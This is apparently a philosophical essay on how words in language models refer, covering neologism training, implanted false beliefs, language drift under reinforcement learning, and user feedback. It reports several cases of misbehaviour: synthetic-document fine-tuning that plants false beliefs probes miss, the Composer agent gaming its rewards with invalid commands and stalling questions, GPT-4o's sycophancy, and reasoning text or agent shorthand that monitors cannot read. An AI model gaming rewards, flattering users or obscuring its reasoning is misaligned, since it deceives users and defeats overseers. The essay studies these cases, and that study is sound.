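Another task shows how much the researchers' choice can matter. They trained models on inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, each named with six random letters. The models could often write out a function's definition, such as $x + 14$. But the inputs ran only from −99 to 98, and infinitely many functions agree with $x + 14$ over that range and differ outside it, so the examples alone don't determine the function. Kripke raised a similar puzzle about what a person means by "plus". The program that generated the examples, however, computed $x + 14$.

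In a further task, the functions had no names. The models identified the two functions that had produced the training data more often than chance, though their accuracy was low, so a model can apparently learn something about a thing without having a word for it.

### Words trained from examples

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only the vectors for those words. To teach a word for single-sentence answers, they ended each prompt with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and paired the prompt with a one-sentence reply. The word's vector began as a copy of the vector for "accurate", and training adjusted it until it made such replies likely.

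They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

$$\frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{training score} - \text{normal score}}.$$

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. Using the new word closed 98 per cent of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. Across seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, the average was 92 per cent.

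The researchers then asked the model what its new words meant, although they had never trained it on definitions. It described the replies linked to the wrong-answer word as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Since a model can make up a definition, they tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the same behaviour followed. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. Full definitions, which a second model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. The best one-word synonyms closed 39 per cent.

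The check tests whether a definition has the same effect as the word, which is slightly different from having the same meaning. The definition of the wrong-answer word scored 127 per cent, so it produced worse answers than the training examples did. It was an instruction to reply with a random word from a short list, or to misspell things and leave sentences unfinished. But an answer can be wrong without any of that, as when someone says that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

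Some of the synonyms were odd, such as "lack", which Gemma listed for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 per cent of the way to a single sentence. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this *machine-only synonyms*, because they work on models but people see no connection in meaning.

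This is a reason to be careful with a model's explanations of its own vocabulary. A definition may pass the plug-in test and still mislead human readers, because its words affect them differently than they affect the model. But I wouldn't infer from this that "lack" means "brief" for Gemma. "Give me a lack answer" isn't normal English, and a person might also guess that it asks for an answer with something missing. To show that the word's meaning had changed, we would have to find the same effect in ordinary sentences, such as "The project failed for lack of money."

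A word can also set off a behaviour without standing for it, as a password opens an account without describing what is inside. In Hewitt and colleagues' method, the model can read the new word but can't write it, so the word may be only a trigger of this kind. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained new words for undesirable traits, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports, and let the model write the words too. Their training included questions about which of two answers showed more of the trait and which change would remove it. A model that can use a word to sort examples it hasn't seen seems closer to having a name for the trait.

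Perhaps the best candidate for a wholly new referent is another word that Hewitt and colleagues trained to stand for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. English has no word for this property, and Gemma can't look up Gemini's probabilities. Even so, prompts using the new word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for prompts that gave five examples instead. Gemini's probabilities determine whether the word applies to an answer, regardless of what Gemma outputs or its users believe.

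### False beliefs and names for nothing

Fine-tuning can also change what a model claims about something without giving the word for it a new referent. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to believe that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model write documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, that treated this as true. Then they fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

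To test how far such beliefs spread, they gave the models tasks like writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained this way usually applied the false claim, and for most kinds of claim they kept asserting it when a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often dropped it when challenged in a similar way.

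Nothing in this suggests that "cake" had changed its meaning. One of the fine-tuned models, reasoning at length, acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and chose 450°F anyway. It could disagree with the common advice about cakes only if "cake" still referred to cakes. Likewise, a model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance is wrong about gravity when it calculates that doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth rather than a quarter. The gravity model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so its beliefs were inconsistent.

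Suppose the synthetic documents had credited the cake temperature to the Bergholt Institute of Baking, which doesn't exist. The model would presumably learn to mention the institute as fluently as it mentions real ones. But the chain of use behind the name would end at the program that wrote the documents. The name would refer to nothing, like "Vulcan", which nineteenth-century astronomers gave to a planet they thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit.

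An overseer has to correct these mistakes differently. The claim about cakes needs a different number, which anyone can find by baking one. No number would correct the claim that the Bergholt Institute has forty staff, because the institute doesn't exist. Finding no record of the institute is also weaker evidence of a mistake than a burnt cake is, since small institutes don't always leave much trace.

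The two can occur together. One of the implanted claims was that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. "Indonesia" and "BRICS" both refer, but if the model then discusses the consequences of "the withdrawal", that phrase refers to nothing.

Looking inside the model may not reveal such claims. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were mainly claims about recent events.

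### How "Madagascar" moved

A name's referent can also change without anyone intending it. Gareth Evans gave the standard example in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973). "Madagascar", or something like it, was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood sailors' reports and applied the name to the island. He intended to use it as the sailors did, so he met Kripke's condition for borrowing a name, and the chain of use leads back to the mainland. Yet the name now refers to the island. Speakers needn't notice such a change, just as in what philosophers call slow switching, where someone unknowingly moves to Twin Earth and the reference of her word "water" gradually changes.

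Evans's explanation was that a name refers to the *dominant source* of the information its users associate with it. At first, some of what Europeans believed about "Madagascar" came from the mainland, but after centuries of visits and maps, almost all of it came from the island. Some of the information can be wrong, because the name's referent depends on where the information came from.

This helps with the cake example. The false information in the forty thousand documents was made up, so it doesn't come from some other kind of thing that "cake" could now refer to. The rest of what the model associates with the word still comes from people who baked cakes. It would be different if a company fine-tuned a model on its internal records, in which "Mercury" is always the billing system. When that model writes "Mercury went down on Tuesday", the information comes from the billing system. "Mercury"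 can probably still refer to the planet too, since the model can keep both senses and use the context to choose between them.

### Reward and drifting language

Reinforcement learning could shift a word's referent without a misunderstanding like Marco Polo's. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on how artificial agents learn to communicate, uses the term *language drift* for changes that degrade the grammar or meaning of a language a system has already learned. It reports that drift arises when developers combine supervised language training with reinforcement learning.

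An early study, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), treated translation as a game between agents that had already learned to produce natural language. When the reward depended only on success in the task, the agents' messages could easily stop resembling natural language. The best remedy both kept the messages probable under a language model and tied them to pictures.

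It makes sense that the first constraint wasn't enough. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a similar measure of probability to detect messages that had become ungrammatical. But if two agents both start using "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, their sentences stay grammatical and they win the game as often as before, so the reward does nothing to reverse the swap. A person listening in would misunderstand any message about cats or dogs.

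Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, looked at the same risk in training with verifiable rewards. Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and this training often scores only the answer. Sullivan and Koller proved that such training sets no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised training on worked examples does. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

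$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities with which people would write each chain of thought and answer to the question $x$.

This quantity also measures things other than changes in meaning. Suppose people answer a two-choice question correctly 90 per cent of the time, with no written reasoning. A model that gets it wrong once in 100 tries has a drift of about 0.14, and one that gets it wrong once in 10,000 has a drift of about 0.60. Drift grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero, even if the model uses English in the ordinary way. Sullivan and Koller argue that if a model wrote the same faulty reasoning as people and still reached the right answer, its interpretation of the reasoning must have changed. The model might instead be ignoring what it wrote, although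 Sullivan and Koller did check that the models in their own experiments used the reasoning they wrote.

Those experiments are more informative about whether readers can follow a model's reasoning. Copies of three small models were trained on school mathematics problems, some with supervised examples and others with rewards. Other models then tried to guess the final answer from a shortened chain of thought, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reward-trained copies' reasoning was harder to follow. Reward-trained copies of the same model were also worse at following each other than supervised copies were, so each training run seems to have changed the reasoning in a different way. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no such effect.

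In a problem about dog grooming, one Llama model confused the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog, which wasn't in the problem. Sullivan and Koller take this as a change in what the model's terms refer to. People talk this way too, as when a vet's receptionist says "the spaniel comes to £40", meaning the bill for its treatment. We can't tell from a single example whether the phrase had a new meaning for the model, was loose shorthand, or was a mistake.

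### Odd words in reasoning text

The reasoning of some larger models contains ordinary words whose usual meanings make no sense in context. *The unintelligibility is ours* points out that words such as "marinade" and "illusions" appear in excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max published by METR, which evaluates AI systems. One line from GPT-5 reads, in full, "Ear illusions." Agents may do something similar when they write to each other. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), the start-up Emergence found that agents running on models such as Claude, Gemini and Grok developed shorthand and new word meanings, and that up to half of their messages were incomprehensible to people.

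Text can be hard to read even when its words keep their usual meanings. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse constructions known to take more effort to read, such as nouns turned into verbs. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge, and "land" is existing programmers' slang for merging.

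A word can also become much more common without any change of reference. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, its models began often using goblins and gremlins in metaphors after training for a "Nerdy" personality unintentionally rewarded such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the Nerdy personality accounted for 66.7 per cent of them but only 2.5 per cent of responses. Calling a software fault a little goblin works as a metaphor because "goblin" still means a mischievous creature. If everyone kept calling faults goblins, the word might eventually get a second sense, as "bug" did.

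Someone who monitors a model's reasoning should therefore treat a line like "Ear illusions." as something they haven't understood, because the plain English reading could be wrong, and so could the assumption that it has a secret meaning.

### Telling the cases apart

It helps to start with whether the word had a use before the fine-tuning.

| What fine-tuning changed | Before | After | Example |
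|---|---|---|---|
| New referent | The word stood for nothing | It stands for something | "City 50337" |
| Changed referent | It stood for one thing | It stands for another | "Mercury", in talk about billing |
| Changed belief | It stood for something | It stands for the same thing, and the model makes different claims about it | "cake" |

If the word is new, we can look for what the training examples depended on. For City 50337 they depended on a set of coordinates, and for the Bergholt Institute they would depend on nothing outside the documents.

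If the word is old, one can try the suspected new meaning in a wide range of sentences. Suppose a model says "Cakes bake at 450°F", which would be reasonable if "cake" now meant pizza. If the model still says that cakes have icing and birthday candles, the better explanation is that its belief about cakes has changed. In the dog example, reading "the cost of the dog" as the cost of the grooming might make the arithmetic correct. If the same reading also made sense of the model's work on new problems about vets and kennels, that would be decent evidence that the referent had changed. The test needs new sentences because an ingenious reader can make almost any false sentence true by reinterpreting one of its words.

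Asking the model what it means is less reliable. Marco Polo would have sincerely said that he meant the same place as the sailors.

Sometimes the model's behaviour won't settle what a word refers to. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on assay reports in which a clerk has typed "lead" wherever the instrument found tin. The model then writes "3.2 mg of lead" about a sample of tin. On Evans's view, "lead" may have started to refer to tin in this model's reports, because tin is the source of the information. On Koch's view, the word presumably still refers to lead and the report is false. In either case, the customer will take "lead" to mean lead, and a technician who tests the sample for lead will find none.

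## Counting use and feedback after release

After a model is released, people rate and correct its answers, and some use it for tasks its developer never trained it for. If training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world, perhaps some of these later events can too, though that depends largely on whether the feedback ever changes the weights.

### Ratings from users

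Users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers helped change the weights of GPT-4o, one of its models, in an April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals it used in reinforcement learning.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, changed its system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

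OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI thinks that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

People press the thumbs-up button for different reasons. A man who asks how to descale a kettle may try the method and press the button because it worked. A woman who asks whether to quit her job may press it as soon as she reads that quitting would be brave, before anything has happened that could show whether the advice was good. Her rating depends only on whether she liked the answer, but the two ratings count the same in training. So a rating carries information about the subject of an answer only if the user found something out about that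 subject before giving it.

This may be why OpenAI still finds the ratings useful. It points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and someone whose computer has just rejected a command has learned something about the command. But people can also give a thumbs-down to a true answer they didn't want to hear.

Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns. The trial was a poor check on the training because an answer that pleased people without helping them would do well in both.

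### Accepted code

Feedback on code looks more promising, because a program either works or doesn't. Many programming tools suggest code as the programmer types, and she can accept or ignore each suggestion. RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent* describes an open-source tool that treats accepted suggestions as positive feedback and rejected ones as negative, and updates the model's weights while people work. Dong (2024) reported in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* that learning from programmers' behaviour in their editors improved one company's model as much as doubling its size and using ten times more fine-tuning data would have.

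Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how they train Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands in the code editor Cursor. They release a version of the model, collect billions of tokens of people's interactions with it, and turn users' responses into rewards. They then adjust the weights, test the new version for unexpected problems and release it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 per cent more often after this training, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

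Whether a programmer accepts a code suggestion depends on her first impression of it and on whether it interrupts her. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), programmers accepted 4.9 per cent of suggestions that appeared without a delay, 15.4 per cent when the tool waited for a fixed time, and 18.6 per cent when it adapted the delay to their behaviour. A model trained to increase acceptance in a tool like this would be rewarded partly for good timing.

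A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less. GitHub makes a model that proposes a programmer's next edit, and one of its updates raised the acceptance rate by 23.2 per cent while showing suggestions 18.8 per cent less often. If these are relative changes, and the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that people accept, then the number of accepted suggestions changed by a factor of

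$$0.812 \times 1.232 \approx 1.00.$$

Programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want. This was an improvement, because they had complained about too many suggestions. But the acceptance rate alone wouldn't show whether the model had become better at writing code or at judging when not to make a suggestion.

Whether an edit stays in the code depends on more of the world, because people run programs and colleagues review them. Suppose Composer writes a sorting program that drops duplicates. If the programmer runs it on a list of orders and sees that one of two identical orders is missing, she will remove the program, and the feedback will depend on what the program did. But Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If nobody notices the missing orders until a customer complains months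 later, the training will already have rewarded the faulty program.

The rewards also had gaps that Composer learned to exploit. At first, the team threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later, it put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when real people are waiting for working code. That seems plausible, although in the second case the team found the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits.

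These tricks are fairly good evidence that Composer has an internal state that tracks a fact. Composer could benefit from a broken command only if something inside it distinguished the tasks it would probably fail from the others. Training would have strengthened that state because the state made this distinction. If the state has content, it is something like "this will probably go badly", a claim about the task that could be wrong.

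GitHub, by contrast, used its customers' acceptance rates only to help choose which finished models to release. It trained its model on editing sessions recorded by volunteers, and then on scores from another model that graded the suggestions. Choosing among finished models is still selection, much as natural selection works on whole animals, but it is coarse. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over one summer and released none of them. Picking one of thirty would have conveyed at most $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits, just under five yes-or-no answers. Natural selection is also coarse, but its effects accumulate over a great many generations, whereas GitHub had released three major updates. The volunteers' edits and the grader probably had far more influence than the acceptance rates on what the model's individual states track.

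### Corrections that leave the weights alone

When the chemist types, "No, that should be 0.32," the model's weights usually don't change, but the correction can still work very well. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much such feedback helps a model repair an answer in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*.

They started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about software and mathematics, and a strong model's answers to them. A second model then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, each with a different kind of mistake, for a total of 2,000. One kind of mistake left out a crucial detail, so that a command to delete a website's inactive users became a command to delete all its users. The second model also wrote the feedback, explaining how to fix each mistake.

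The researchers asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to improve each answer with and without the feedback. A stronger model judged whether each revision had fixed the mistake. They repeated the comparison with 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations, leaving out requests that were only a matter of taste, such as asking for a vegan version of a recipe.

| Source of the feedback | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
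|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted mistakes | Small | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 42.7 and 77.9 per cent for the small model on planted mistakes, so the gain was more than 30 percentage points on either set of figures. The results for real conversations are less certain, because the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with human ones there (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement was good on the planted mistakes (0.81).

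Even telling the models only that an answer was wrong helped. In a smaller test, this raised the large model's rate from 86.3 to 89.7 per cent and the small model's from 49.2 to 59.5 per cent. A user who doesn't know the right figure can therefore still improve the answer a little by objecting to it.

None of this changed either model's weights. If the chemist's correction works, the model rewrites her report with 0.32 in it, but the next chemist who opens a new conversation gets the same weights as before. No state in the model is there because it helped to fix the first report. The correction caused the new figure but didn't select anything, because selection requires something to survive or become stronger because of what it did.

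Saving the correction in a database makes it last longer, as a text note such as "Sample 14: 0.32 mg" that the model reads in a later prompt. The note is about sample 14 because the chemist was writing about that sample. If the product kept the notes that led to good answers and deleted the others, the notes would have a selection history, but the weights still wouldn't.

A company could later train on the conversation, but it would first have to recognize which answer was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took the cases where the large model had fixed the mistake only with feedback, and had the judge choose between its two revisions. The judge chose the correct one in 54.6 per cent of the cases with planted mistakes and 34 per cent of those from real conversations. It tended to favour changes of style. A company that used a judge like this to label its training data would often discard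 its users' feedback, and would sometimes train the model to prefer the answer that was still wrong.

### Learning within a prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a conversation can sometimes give a model's states a new function. They suggest that pre-training teaches a model how to learn, because the text contains so many different implicit tasks. The model can then pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. They cite evidence that some models do this by something like gradient descent, the gradual reduction of error used in training, while they process the prompt and without changing any weights.

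In one of Coelho Mollo and Millière's examples, the prompt pairs colour names with amounts of red, green and blue, and the model has to continue the pattern. For "cyan", the right answer is 0, 100, 100. Whether an answer is correct depends on the colour cyan, not just on which words usually go together. They conclude that processing such a prompt should "dynamically select activation patterns" that help the model meet a standard that depends on the world.

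This may not be selection in the sense the theory needs. The model receives the right answers for the other colours in advance, and it never finds out whether its answer for cyan was correct. Still, if it tries out possible rules and keeps the one that best fits the examples, that rule survives because it succeeded. It succeeded at fitting the examples, as in training with a judge's labels. If the person who wrote the prompt had mixed up several colours, the model would fit those mistakes.

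A long conversation with repeated corrections is closer to ordinary learning, because the model gives an answer, the user rejects it and the model tries another. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that if a model's weights had arisen by chance, even a brief period of fine-tuning would begin to give its states functions. They don't say how brief, but if an hour of fine-tuning is enough, it is hard to see why an hour of trial and correction wouldn't be enough too. The function would last only while the text stayed in the context window, so it couldn't explain what the model's states represent in the next user's conversation.

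A less ambitious explanation is that the model can represent the chemist's 0.32 because earlier training presumably favoured states that pass on whatever figure the current text supplies. Such a mechanism can represent a figure it has never handled before. Millikan gives the example of a chameleon whose skin matches a background that no chameleon has ever sat on. Past selection favoured the mechanism that produces such patterns, although this exact pattern is new. Likewise, the model's state would get its function from earlier training and its new content from the conversation.

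### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes that what a model's states represent depends on what people now use the model for, regardless of how it was trained. An AI system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. So a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

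This definition covers the whole system, but the question was about the states inside it. Engineers don't choose those states one by one and often don't know what they do. For this reason, the philosopher Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque neural network can't get functions from anyone's intentions.

The paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped it do so. The paper argues that forming the plates was therefore the minerals' function. In general, a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. If an internal state helps a chatbot answer questions about lead by carrying information about lead,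 then carrying that information is its function, and the state misrepresents when it gets lead wrong.

The paper accepts that historical functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. Its main argument for deployment functions is that they are more relevant to what researchers want to explain. People who study a model's internal states usually want to predict its failures, repair its bad behaviour or make it more useful. They care about how well it does its present job, which may differ from what its training rewarded.

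A defender of the historical view can hardly object that people's purposes already have content, since Coelho Mollo and Millière's judges also know what words mean. But the concrete may not be a case of use without history. The Romans presumably kept using the recipe because harbours built with it lasted, which would give the minerals a history of selection too. The two views differ only about the first batch. Use is enough if the minerals in that batch already had the function of forming plates, but a history of selection is needed if they acquired it only once builders had seen the concrete last and made more. People's intuitions about the first batch probably differ, and it isn't clear that much depends on them.

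A more practical difficulty is that people can use the same system for different purposes. OpenAI's guidelines discourage sycophancy, but some people may go to a chatbot for reassurance. Since the definition counts design, deployment and use, the chatbot has the functions of both informing and reassuring people, and a comforting falsehood performs only the second. We would have to decide whose purpose matters before saying whether the state behind the answer misrepresented anything. That decision is usually easy for a laboratory test, because everyone involved wants the report to give the right amount of lead.

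The deployment view also implies that two identical models can have states with different contents if people use them differently. But the historical view has the same problem with identical models that were trained differently, so this problem gives little reason to prefer either view.

### A model trained for one job and used for another

Suppose a health charity wants to know which medical myths to campaign against. It trains a model to predict how most people would answer a medical question, and rewards the model for matching survey results. Most people surveyed think antibiotics cure colds, so the model learns to answer that they do. A clinic then tests the model on 100 common questions, finds that 90 of its answers are correct, and uses it to advise patients.

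A patient asks about her cold, and the model tells her to take antibiotics. On the historical view, the states behind this answer have the function of tracking public opinion, and they have tracked it accurately. It would be odd to judge medical advice by that standard. On the deployment view, the clinic's system is meant to give correct medical advice, and it has failed because antibiotics don't treat colds.

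However, this verdict applies to the whole system. To find out what the internal states represent, we have to ask how they contribute to good advice. Perhaps they carry information about medicine, in which case they have misrepresented what antibiotics do. Or perhaps they track public opinion, which is useful to the clinic because the public is right about 90 of the 100 questions. In that case the states have worked correctly and the clinic has chosen the wrong tool. On the deployment view, we still have to choose whether the states represent medical facts or public beliefs, just as we had to choose between facts and beliefs when we applied the historical view to preference tuning.

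The clinic has good reason to want the description in terms of public opinion, which it can use to predict that the model will go wrong wherever a myth is popular. Deployment functions were supposed to help predict failures, among other things. A defender of deployment functions could correctly answer that the clinic would find the same pattern by testing the model on popular myths, even if it knew nothing about the charity. But someone would think of running that test because they knew how the charity trained the model.

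The two views would differ less if the clinic retrained the model on doctors' corrections. Training would then strengthen the states that help the model agree with the doctors, including on questions where the public is wrong. Until then, the clinic can say what it wants the model to do, but wanting it doesn't make the model any less likely to give the answer about antibiotics.

### Contact through users

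Use can also connect a word with a thing without giving any internal state a new function. Suppose the chemist types, "I'll call this vial Blue 7." Nothing in the training text mentions the vial, but she has given it a name, and Koch would allow the model to borrow that name for the rest of the conversation. The model is connected to the vial only through her.

The model doesn't need intentions for this if Pepp is right about where its words get their meaning. Pepp's *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* distinguishes a *subjectivist* source of meaning, the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words, from a *consumerist* one, the language the producer is using. On this view, people's words get meaning from both, and a language model's only from the language. This works well for "lead", which had its meaning in English before the model's release, but less well for "Blue 7", which wasn't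 a name for anything until the chemist made it one. Perhaps we could treat her conversation as a very small extension of English with one new name.

Borrowing reference from the user is harder when she has mentioned more than one thing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a general intention to speak as one's community does often doesn't fix what one's words mean, because settling an ambiguity takes a specific intention. Suppose the chemist uploads readings for Blue 7 and Blue 8, and the model writes, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." Her intentions can't decide which vial this sentence is about, since she is reading it to find out. If the model took the figure from the Blue 8 reading, that may be enough to make the sentence about Blue 8. But if it averaged the two readings, there may be no answer. She can ask the model which vial it meant, but its reply will be new text and may not match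 where the figure came from.

The user also has to maintain the connection. Grindrod applies Evans's account of names to language models. On this account, the chemist is a producer of the name because she knows the vial first-hand, while the model can only be a consumer. Suppose the product saves "Blue 7: 0.32 mg" in its memory, and a month later the chemist throws the vial away and sticks its label on a new one. When a colleague asks about Blue 7, the model will report 0.32 mg, and the colleague will think this describes the new vial. The model has no contact with either vial that could reveal the switch, so someone who knows about it has to tell the model.

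## What an overseer may infer from the fact that a term refers

Suppose the model's "Blue 7" still refers to the vial the chemist threw away. The report that Blue 7 held 0.32 mg of lead is then true or false. But the vial is in a landfill, so nobody can check whether the chemist misread the figure before she typed it.

It is tempting, all the same, to get from reference to checking like this:

1. The model's word "lead" refers to lead.
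2. So the report is about lead, and the amount of lead in the sample makes it true or false.
3. So if the report is false, someone can find out.

Step 2 more or less follows from step 1, provided the rest of the sentence has its usual meaning. Step 3 also requires that someone can notice a mismatch between the report and the sample and act on it in time. A theory of how the word became connected with the metal doesn't establish this. Whether it is true depends on the vial, the spectrometer and the people in the laboratory.

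The missing premise is easy to overlook because it is often true. Someone who tells you there is milk in the fridge is usually standing near the fridge. Reynolds thinks language models matter here because they separate abilities that people usually have together, such as talking about something and looking at it.

### What a referent does settle

To check a report, a person has to know what would make it false. A fact-checker who didn't know whether Luke's message was about Peano or Gödel could look up the whole history of the proof and still not know whether to correct the message.

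Content matters even more to researchers who try to read a model's internal states. Suppose they find a state that seems to hold the figure 0.32 while the model writes "3.2 mg of lead". The two figures conflict only if both are about the lead in this sample. If they are, the model may have registered the right figure and reported the wrong one. If the internal 0.32 is instead the smallest amount the instrument can detect, there is no conflict. The researchers can't tell these cases apart without some view of what the state represents.

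This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the researchers need the model's history. They could change the sample's figure and the detection limit separately in the prompt, and see which one the internal state changes with. That would answer their practical question, even if a teleosemanticist still wanted to know what training had selected the state for.

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that we can explain how models respond to correction without a theory of intentions, causal links or selected functions. If a user writes that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the correction becomes part of the text the model is continuing. Raters preferred answers that acknowledged mistakes, so preference tuning made an apology and a new answer the likely continuation. This explains the model's response without mentioning what "Canberra" refers to.

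The same explanation works equally well when the user is wrong. A user could tell a model that the capital is Sydney, and the model might apologize and change a true answer to a false one. We have to know what the sentence is about to call one change a correction and the other a new mistake. But we already know that from ordinary English, so Leighton's point mostly holds.

Leighton also suggests that we can't separate what a claim is about from what would count as getting it wrong and having to withdraw it. This might seem to supply the missing premise. On this view, a claim is about the world if people use it in a practice where others can challenge it, where they would have to withdraw it if the facts were different, and where observations and instrument readings count as reasons to withdraw it. If I say that the train arrives at three and there is no train by a quarter past, I have to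 take it back. So perhaps any claim about the world is open to correction.

However, a practice can have a rule for withdrawing a claim even when nobody can apply the rule. Chemists would withdraw the report about Blue 7 if someone produced a reading of 0.5 mg, although no one can produce that reading. On Leighton's view, the fact that they would withdraw it is part of what makes the report a claim about lead.

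### Izzy and the lead assay

Mandelkern and Linzen end their paper with a man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact is through a screen that displays text and lets him send messages with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen think Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano, despite his isolation, for the same reason Luke's does.

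Reynolds doesn't dispute this, but points out that Izzy has few ways to discover a mistake. Suppose a technician sends Izzy some results to write up and types 3.2 mg of lead instead of 0.32. Izzy could catch the error if another message gave the weight of the whole sample as 2 mg, since a part can't weigh more than the whole. If the messages are consistent, he can't catch it, because he has nothing else to check them against. Bender and Koller's octopus has the same limitation, whether or not its word "coconut" refers.

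Reynolds makes the same point with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." In one case, a calibrated assay produces the figure, and the laboratory keeps logs, tests the instrument against known standards and finds out when a result later causes problems. In the other, a model working only from text writes the sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, and the same amount of lead would make it true. But if the sample had held less lead, the assay would probably have given a lower figure, while the model would still have written 3.2.

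The assay's report is therefore much more *answerable* to the sample, because a mismatch between the two is more likely to affect whether anyone produces, accepts or withdraws the report. Answerability comes in degrees. A figure from this morning's assay is more answerable than one copied from yesterday's database, because an overnight change in the sample could affect only the assay figure.

### Inherited and live answerability

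The text-only model still has some connection to lead. If asked for the melting point of lead, it will probably give about 327°C. Chemists measured this temperature, found errors in one another's measurements and corrected their books, and the model learned from the corrected books. Reynolds calls this *derivative* answerability, because the model inherits the effects of other people's corrections. *Live* answerability requires that a mismatch arising now can affect what the system produces now.

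For a model to inherit answerability, its training must preserve the effect of corrections that people made by checking text against the facts. It isn't enough that the text came from people who were talking about lead. Suppose a model learned about lead paint mainly from a paint company's leaflets, which the company rewrote whenever readers found them unconvincing. The word "lead" in those leaflets refers to lead, but the company made its corrections to increase sales. Reynolds uses propaganda to make the same point. This condition is stricter than Lederman and Mahowald's, which the leaflets meet because it requires only intelligibility.

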